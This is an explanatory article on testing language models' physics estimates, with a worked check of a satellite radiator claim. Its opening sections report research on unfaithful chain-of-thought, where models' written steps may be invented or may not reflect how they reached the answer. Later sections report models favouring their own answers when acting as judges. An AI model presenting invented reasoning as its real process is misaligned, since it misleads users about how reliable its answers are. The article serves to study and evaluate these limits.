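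| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Before the errors were planted, Gemma got 86.5% of the word problems right, 74.8% of the exam questions and 57.9% of the hard reasoning tasks. So the planted errors did more damage where the model was weaker, as the reply predicts. The true difference may be smaller than the table shows, because two people who reviewed a random sample of the answers put the rate for the hard reasoning tasks at 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels.

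But a question can be difficult without needing a long calculation. Among the exam subjects, planted errors did the most damage in "global facts" (53.7%), which mainly tests recall. Many of the errors planted there were confident false statements, such as a claim that one option was clearly right. A model that is uncertain of a fact may follow such a statement, much as it follows a hint.

The arithmetic results are more relevant. When Jia and Mu changed a number in the worked solution to a school word problem, Gemma gave a wrong answer 3.9% of the time. In harder arithmetic with several operations, the same kind of change led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while false statements in words led to one only 18.6% of the time.

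Even on the easy problems, ignoring a planted error does not prove that the original steps were useless. The model could still read the question, so it may have recalculated the figure without mentioning it. Jia and Mu also point out that their test shows only whether the steps affect the answer. Steps with no effect could still accurately describe what the network did.

DeepSeek's model mostly resisted the errors, which Jia and Mu attribute to its training in checking its own work. They changed the steps that come after the model's think tokens, so it may also have resisted the errors because those tokens already contained the answer. If so, the visible steps were closer to a write-up of the solution than to the calculation itself. That would matter to users of current reasoning models, which usually think before they reply. All three models in the study were small, so the results may not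 carry over to the leading ones.

Other evidence on the reply is mixed. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that models acknowledged hints most often on two of the harder mathematics sets, which is consistent with the reply. But *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) found more unfaithful reasoning on very easy and very hard problems than on those in between. It also found that reasoning about logic and mathematics was more often faithful than reasoning about facts or specialized subjects. In a feasibility check, a model's explanation of a multiplication would then be more trustworthy than its explanation of where the inputs came from.

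*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, and found that less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain. The correlation was strongest (0.48 to 0.88) for answers that depended on steps that should have been irrelevant, judging by their meaning. This result and the finding that unfaithfulness is mainly a problem of easy questions, where we would expect more certainty, can both be true, because an answer can be unfaithful by ignoring the written steps or by depending on the wrong ones.

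The reply seems right for problems that are long but within a model's ability, but it fails for problems beyond that ability. The model isn't working those problems out, so the written steps can't be how it reached its answer, and it may invent them, as it did with the cosine. A user can rarely tell from the model's answer whether a hard problem was within its ability.

### Ranges that are too narrow

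Epstein and colleagues tested stated confidence with FermiEval, a set of Science Olympiad questions whose answers are powers of ten. They asked models for ranges that should contain the true answer with a given probability. On the 500 test questions, the models' 99% ranges contained the true answer only about 65% of the time.

Asking for more certainty hardly changed the result. The table gives the figures for GPT-4o-mini, the only model for which the researchers could get enough token probabilities.

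| Confidence requested | Truth inside the stated range | Truth inside a range built from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The researchers built a range from token probabilities by taking the most likely powers of ten until their combined probability reached the target. Suppose the model gives 50% to 10⁵, 30% to 10⁶, 12% to 10⁴ and 8% to 10⁷. The three most likely add up to 92%, so the 90% range runs from 10⁴ to 10⁶.

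GPT-4o-mini's probabilities were therefore a better guide to its accuracy than the ranges it wrote. They were still too confident at the 99% level, and most people who use a chat assistant never see them. The new ranges scored better at 95% and 99% but worse at 90% on a measure that penalizes both misses and wide ranges.

The other correction, conformal adjustment, widens a model's ranges according to its past mistakes. You ask the model questions with known answers and record how far each true answer falls outside the stated range. If you use 500 questions and want 99% of future ranges to contain the true answer, you widen both ends of every range by the fifth-largest miss. If that miss were 3 powers of ten, a stated range of 10⁴ to 10⁶ would become 10¹ to 10⁹.

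The adjustment brought the ranges very close to their targets for every model tested. It also cut GPT-4o-mini's penalty score at the 99% level by 54%, so the better coverage outweighed the extra width. However, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and only if new questions resemble those used for the adjustment. Someone asking about an unusual machine doesn't have hundreds of similar machines with known answers. A corrected range can also be too wide to be useful. For example, a range from 10 watts to a billion watts would not settle whether a generator can supply a village.

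Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model considers only some of the answers it has reason to think possible, and treats them as the whole set. If those answers hold 65% of the probability, then even a range that covers all of them will contain the truth only about 65% of the time. That would explain why asking for 99% confidence instead of 90% made so little difference. The assumption fits the results, but the researchers did not look inside a network to test it.

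The models were small, inexpensive ones from 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the 65% figure does not reliably indicate how a leading model of late 2026 would perform. Errors in the answer key, such as the wrong number of pennies for Pennsylvania, would have to be very common to explain the 34-point shortfall.

### Why thirty answers can be little better than one

If a model's ranges are unreliable, one alternative is to ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers vary. Epstein and colleagues show that, if their explanation is right, combining the ends of many stated ranges would recover the full spread of answers that the model's information supports. But that spread may be centred on the wrong value.

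Suppose a model wrongly takes the area of a car roof to be 8 square metres instead of 2. The most solar energy the roof could actually collect on a sunny day is 10 kWh. Because the other inputs vary slightly, five attempts give 32, 36, 40, 45 and 50 kWh. Their average on a logarithmic scale, the usual one for Fermi estimates, is 40 kWh. A thousand more attempts would also average about 40 kWh, because they would all use the same wrong area. The five answers agree to within a factor of 1.6, but their average is four times the true value.

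*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* measures how much of the error in real Fermi estimates is shared across a model's repeated answers to the same question. The researchers had 15 models answer 529 questions, about 350 times each. They split each answer's error into a shared part, which is the model's average error on that question, and a remainder that varies between attempts. In the typical model, the shared part accounted for 90.6% of the variance.

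Averaging can reduce only the other 9.4%. With 30 answers that part shrinks to 9.4 ÷ 30, or 0.3%, so 90.9% of the original variance is left. The effective number of independent answers is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of answers and ρ is the shared fraction. For 30 answers and a ρ of 0.906, it comes to 1.1. That is why combining 30 answers from one model hardly helped in the results described earlier.

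Using different models helps a little more. Single answers from two different models had errors with a correlation of 0.59, and by the same formula 30 such answers are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of one model. But none of the 4,928 combinations tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model. Making the answers more random changed the error by about 1% at most.

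The study doesn't establish why models make the same mistakes. They may have learned from similar text, or the questions may be easy to misread in the same way. Errors in the answer key would also make models appear to share mistakes, but they are not the main cause. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer, and removing these made little difference.

Agreement can be more informative when a model chooses among a few labels, as in the PHYSDOX experiments, but one in five unanimous verdicts there was still wrong.

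If all the answers share an error, only changing something they have in common will expose it. In the roof example, giving the model the roof's measurements would lower its estimate from 40 kWh to 10 kWh, but repeating the question would not, no matter how many times it was asked.

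## How to test an estimate: a worked example

Suppose a company says its satellite in low orbit will shed 100 kW of computer heat through a 20-square-metre radiator. The amount of heat is realistic, since *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) analyses AI satellites that turn 100 kW of solar power into heat.

A fluent answer might be, "Space is extremely cold, so a radiator of this size is ample." That answer uses neither the 100 kW nor the 20 square metres, so the same reasoning would apply to a radiator of any size. It is also wrong about the effect of the cold. A vacuum can't carry heat away as air or water can, so a satellite loses heat only by radiating it, mostly as infrared light. Cold surroundings just mean that little radiation comes back.

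A reasoned answer would start from the Stefan-Boltzmann law, which gives the power P that a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

Here A is the radiating area, T is the temperature in kelvin, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε is the ratio of the power the surface radiates to what a perfect emitter would radiate at the same temperature, and 0.9 is typical for a good radiator.

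At 300 K (27 °C), each side of the panel radiates 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ = 413 watts per square metre. A panel that radiates from both sides sheds 827 watts per square metre, so 20 square metres shed 16.5 kW. Shedding 100 kW would take about 121 square metres, so the claimed area is too small by a factor of 6. Solving for temperature shows that 20 square metres would be enough only at about 470 K (197 °C).

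This calculation leaves out the heat that the radiator absorbs from the sun and the Earth. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) calculates that a radiator needs 25% more area (151 square metres here) if it absorbs 20% as much heat as it emits, and 67% more (202 square metres) if it absorbs 40%. The calculation also assumes that both sides of the radiator have a clear view of space, although the satellite itself usually blocks part of it. Correcting either omission would increase the estimated area and make the claim less plausible. Only a hotter radiator would make the claim much more plausible.

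### Units and limiting cases

Checking the units takes a few seconds. Multiplying W/(m²·K⁴) by m² and K⁴ gives watts, as it should. This check would catch a missing area or a temperature raised to the wrong power.

A unit check would not catch the error if a model left out the second side of the panel and answered 242 square metres, because the factor of 2 has no unit. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (Hofmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about factors like 4π and calls matching units necessary but not sufficient.

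Models also rarely make unit errors. *CMPhysBench* (2025) sorted the mistakes 17 models made on problems about the physics of materials. Fewer than 1% of roughly 6,500 errors involved units or dimensions, and the most common error for nearly every model was misusing a concept. Those models are now old, but even then a correct unit was weak evidence of a correct answer.

A limiting case is an extreme situation whose outcome you already know. For example, a radiator surrounded by objects at its own temperature should lose no net heat, because it absorbs as much as it emits. The formula above still gives 827 watts per square metre, which shows that it omits absorbed heat. Turyshev's fuller formula passes the test because it divides the heat load by the emitted power minus the absorbed power, so the required area grows without limit as the two powers become equal.

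Full sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre. A black panel that faces the sun and absorbs 90% of this light takes in 1,225 watts per square metre. That is more than the 827 it can radiate at 300 K, so the panel would warm the computers.

Some limits are correct but uninformative. If the radiator became infinitely hot, the required area would shrink to zero, but knowing that doesn't help us judge this design. Choosing a useful case takes some knowledge of the situation. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) reported that models could analyse special cases when told to but seldom found useful ones themselves, so it is safer to name the case in the question.

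### Changing one input

If the heat load doubles to 200 kW, the area should double to 242 square metres. This is a fairly easy test, because even someone guessing would expect twice the heat to need twice the radiator area.

Changing the temperature is a more revealing test. At 350 K the area should fall to (300/350)⁴ = 0.54 of its value at 300 K, or about 65 square metres. A model that scaled the area in inverse proportion to temperature would give 104. You can check the ratio on a calculator without reading the model's explanation.

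A correct response to such a change is better evidence of calculation than a polished derivation. Many textbooks derive the standard formulas, so a model could reproduce a derivation without having used it to get its number. Suppose a model that calculates has a 95% chance of giving an answer near 65 square metres, and one that guesses has a 10% chance. A correct response then multiplies the odds that the model calculated by 9.5. If both would write equally good derivations, reading the derivation does not change the odds.

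Checking the ratio alone can't detect a wrong constant factor. A model that forgot the second side would still get the ratio right, going from 242 to 131 square metres. The test also shows how the model handled the new question, which may differ from how it produced its first answer.

Models used to make more mistakes when the numbers in a problem were changed. *ABench-Physics* (2025) found that this cut accuracy on physics problems by 22.5% on average. Later that year, *EngiBench* (2025) reported a smaller fall, from 82.9% to 81.5%, when engineering problems had slightly different wording or numbers. In 2026, Ran and colleagues tested models on 1,730 versions of their textbook problems with new numbers and found no significant drop for any model configuration. A memorized answer would be wrong for the new numbers, so the models must have worked out the answers to most of these versions.

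Changing a condition so that the usual method fails is now a more useful test. Models solved only 42% of the hardest traps that Ran and colleagues built this way, which pushed a standard approximation outside its valid range. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) describes a similar weakness in strong models, which sometimes give a familiar textbook result instead of the one requested.

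For the radiator, you could tell the model that one side faces the sun and has a white coating that absorbs 20% of the light. The panel then absorbs 272 watts per square metre and radiates a net 555, so it needs 180 square metres. A model that still answers 121 has applied the formula without accounting for the sunlight.

You can also change something that should make no difference, such as the satellite's launch year. In one problem from *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a small Qwen model had to find the force on an object moving in a circle, and the question mentioned the temperature of a nearby wall. When that temperature was 18 °C, the same number as the correct force of 18 newtons, the probability the model gave to the correct answer dropped, a shift equivalent to a factor of about 10. The model's answer was wrong at every wall temperature, so the answers alone would not have shown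 the effect.

### A second route to the same number

Another way to test 121 square metres is to scale up from designs that other people have worked out.

| Design | Published figure | Area for 100 kW |
|---|---|---|
| *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* | 40 kW from 19 m², both sides, at 370 K | 47 m² |
| Turyshev, base case | 2,500 m² of radiating surface for 1 MW of computing | 250 m², or 125 m² of two-sided panel |
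| *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) | 370 W/m² from one side at 20 to 30 °C | 270 m² |
| *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) | About 2 kW from a 2 m × 3 m radiator | 300 m² |

All four areas are well above 20 square metres. The lowest is for a hot radiator that emits perfectly and absorbs no heat. Turyshev's 125 is very close to 121, but this is partly luck, because that design also allows for absorbed heat and for the satellite's other electrical loads.

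This method catches errors of a factor of 10 or more. It would have caught the missing side only if the comparison designs agreed more closely with one another. It also isn't fully independent, because radiator designers use the Stefan-Boltzmann law too.

A comparison can also mislead. The 40 kW in the first row is an estimate for a Starlink V2 mini satellite, and photographs suggest that its radiators are two to three times smaller than 19 square metres. At 370 K, radiators that small could shed no more than about 20 kW, so the satellite most likely does not continuously shed 40 kW through them. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* suggests that the solar panels may be less efficient than assumed or that batteries may store part of the power. Scaling from the photographs as if the radiators shed the full 40 kW would give 16 to 24 square metres for 100 kW, which would make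 the company's claim seem reasonable.

Knowing the usual size of an answer helps, but it doesn't replace calculating it. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested both approaches on medical physics tasks, such as setting a radiation dose or the thickness of a shielding wall. Half of the results to be checked contained an error, usually a large one. A program that only checked whether a result was in the usual range caught 37% of the errors. Five language models, working without tools, each caught at least 96.7% of the errors and wrongly rejected at most 4% of the correct results.

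### Bounds and the premise that would reverse the verdict

At 300 K, the radiator needs an area of at least 109 square metres, even if it emits perfectly, absorbs nothing and has a clear view of space on both sides.

The test should also assume a generous temperature. Turyshev points out that a radiator at 350 K is already at 77 °C, and the chips have to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow into it. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* uses 370 K, citing Elon Musk's statement that graphics chips are designed to run at that temperature. Even at 400 K (127 °C), a perfect radiator of 20 square metres would shed only 58 kW, so the claim fails at any temperature ordinary chips are likely to tolerate.

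A bound depends on a complete list of inputs. If the satellite had a second radiator that nobody mentioned, the bound would still be correct for the panel but not for the whole satellite.

The last step is to state what would have to be true for the claim to work. Here the radiator would have to run at about 470 K, so the company would need either a heat pump or electronics that survive that heat. A heat pump moves heat from cooler chips to a hotter radiator, but the radiator must also shed the power the pump uses. An ideal pump that took in the heat at 350 K would use at least 48 kW and have to raise the radiator to about 519 K. No physical law forbids this, so it would be wrong to answer just "impossible". The reader can learn what to ask the company from a more specific answer, such as "impossible without a radiator near 200 °C".

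Once the limit is known, including it in the question helps. In a further experiment on impossible beams and disks, Yang and Wang added a sheet that gave the limit and stated whether the load or speed was above it. Models then rejected 79 of 80 impossible cases in one answer format and all 80 in another. Since the sheet contained the word "above", the models may have followed the wording without applying any mechanics.

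### Fresh attempts

If you ask a model to check its answer in the same conversation, it can see that answer, which can make it less likely to change it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by asking models for the latitudes of cities and then letting them reconsider. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see its first choice and 13.1% of the time when it could. When it could see its first choice and got no new advice, it never changed its answer.

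A model that changes its answers more often does not necessarily correct more errors. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 85% to 95% of the checks that reasoning models make while solving mathematics problems merely confirm the earlier step. A model that writes "let me verify this" therefore usually confirms what it already had. Many of the steps checked were presumably right, so the figure does not show that the checks are poor.

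Nusrat's repeat runs are better evidence, because every question had a known answer. GPT-6 Luna got 39 of 600 calculations wrong. When it answered the same questions a day later, it got 19 of those 39 right and gave the same wrong value for 12. Comparing the two runs would therefore have exposed about two thirds of its original errors. The other four models that Nusrat ran twice repeated the same wrong value for between 8% and 29% of their errors.

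These questions supplied all the inputs. Fresh attempts help much less when the model has to guess the inputs. For the radiator, a second attempt would probably reveal a misplaced decimal point, but both attempts might assume the same wrong temperature.

Even in a new conversation, the model isn't an impartial judge of its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had written it itself as when another model had. So it is better to ask for a new estimate than for an opinion on the old one.

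Using a different model for one of the checks may help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on software and documents with planted errors. One review by the original model plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. Moving a model's review to a fresh conversation gave no significant advantage. Both results are weak evidence, because the experiment's records are incomplete and the second model may simply have been better.

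### Recomputing in code

The whole radiator calculation fits on one line of Python:

```
100000 / (2 * 0.9 * 5.67e-8 * 300**4)
```

The result is 120.96. Running this line rules out arithmetic errors, which the best models still make, though rarely. The four strongest models in Nusrat's test scored between 99.3% and 100% without tools. In 2,100 answers, they misplaced a decimal point three times, making a radiation dose ten times too large or too small. An error like that would turn 121 square metres into 12 and make the company's claim look sound.

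Code also makes the inputs visible, so anyone can see the 2 for the two sides and the 300 for the temperature and ask where they came from. The program would still run if those values were wrong.

*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) gives an idea of how much automatic checking misses. Its program extracted mathematical identities from a model's reasoning as the model wrote and tested them numerically. It found a violation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, and found none in the rest. When the program reported a violation to the model, 21% to 51% of those answers ended up correct.

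### A wrong fact that every test shares

Suppose a model recalled the constant σ as 5.67 × 10⁻⁷, which is ten times too large. It would calculate that the satellite needs only 12 square metres and accept the claim. The units would still match, the limiting cases would still come out right, and raising the temperature to 350 K would still cut the area to 54% of its earlier value. Fresh attempts and a Python calculation would give the same result. Even the second route would miss the error if the model calculated the comparison designs with the same constant.

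A leading model is very unlikely to get such a famous constant wrong, but errors are more likely for the emissivity of a particular coating or the highest safe temperature of a new chip.

Nusrat found a real case of this in radiotherapy. Some calculations specify the machine's output at slightly more than 100 cm from the radiation source, but the treatment point is at exactly 100 cm. The radiation is stronger at this closer point, so the calculation needs a correction for distance. Leaving it out gives the patient 3% to 6.5% too much radiation.

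In a follow-up test of this mistake, Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. It then checked a colleague's results, accepting all 20 that omitted the correction and rejecting 19 of the 20 correct ones. Asking for more reasoning on the original questions helped only a little, and 14 of 20 answers still lacked the correction. In some answers, the model wrote that no correction was necessary.

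A model can also apply the correction in its own calculations but fail to detect that a worksheet omits it. GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of 20 calculations but accepted 16 of 20 otherwise complete worksheets that lacked it, another example of a model accepting a procedure because it looks complete. Claude Opus 5.5 made no mistakes in its own calculations or with the worksheets, but it accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results when it was given only the colleague's final number.

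A final number may be correct even when the working behind it contains errors. In a different calculation, four of Luna's seven accepted answers contained two mistakes that nearly cancelled out. The only reliable way to guard against a fact that the model has wrong is to use a source outside the model, such as a data sheet, a textbook or a specialist.

### When an unaided estimate is enough

The decision depends mainly on the margin, which for the radiator is 121 ÷ 20, or about 6. The limits in this table are judgements based on the sizes of the errors above, and nobody has tested them as a standard.

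| Margin | What the verdict needs |
|---|---|
| More than 100 | An unaided estimate from a leading model, plus a check that it chose the right limiting quantity |
| 3 to 100 | An unaided estimate, if the main inputs are given or well known and a fresh attempt agrees; otherwise a source for the inputs |
| 1.1 to 3 | Code for the arithmetic and a source for every input that could change the verdict |
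| Less than 1.1 | A detailed analysis or a measurement |

The first row does not apply to small models that have to guess the inputs, like those in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. In the second row, a misplaced decimal point could still reverse a verdict with a margin below 10, so the calculation is worth running in code if much depends on the answer.

The last row reflects the precision of the inputs. Yang and Wang found that all their impossible beams within 3% of the limit could become possible if the numbers in the question had been rounded. Beams at least 10% beyond the limit stayed impossible at every combination of rounded values they checked.

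Near the edge of a row, the most and least favourable inputs are a better guide than the margin. A claim can be rejected if it fails even with the most favourable inputs. The 20-square-metre radiator fails even at 400 K, so an unaided estimate is enough to reject it for ordinary chips. Accepting a claim requires it to pass with the least favourable inputs. A 300-square-metre radiator at 300 K would pass even if it absorbed 40% as much heat as it emitted, although the company would still have to show that it could launch and unfold such a panel.

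A radiator of 60 square metres at 350 K would be much harder to judge. The estimated requirement is 65 square metres, only 1.09 times the claimed area. A perfect emitter would need 59, so the claim would just pass, but absorbed heat equal to 20% of the emission would raise the estimate to 82. The model could not settle this without measured values for the coating and the orbit.
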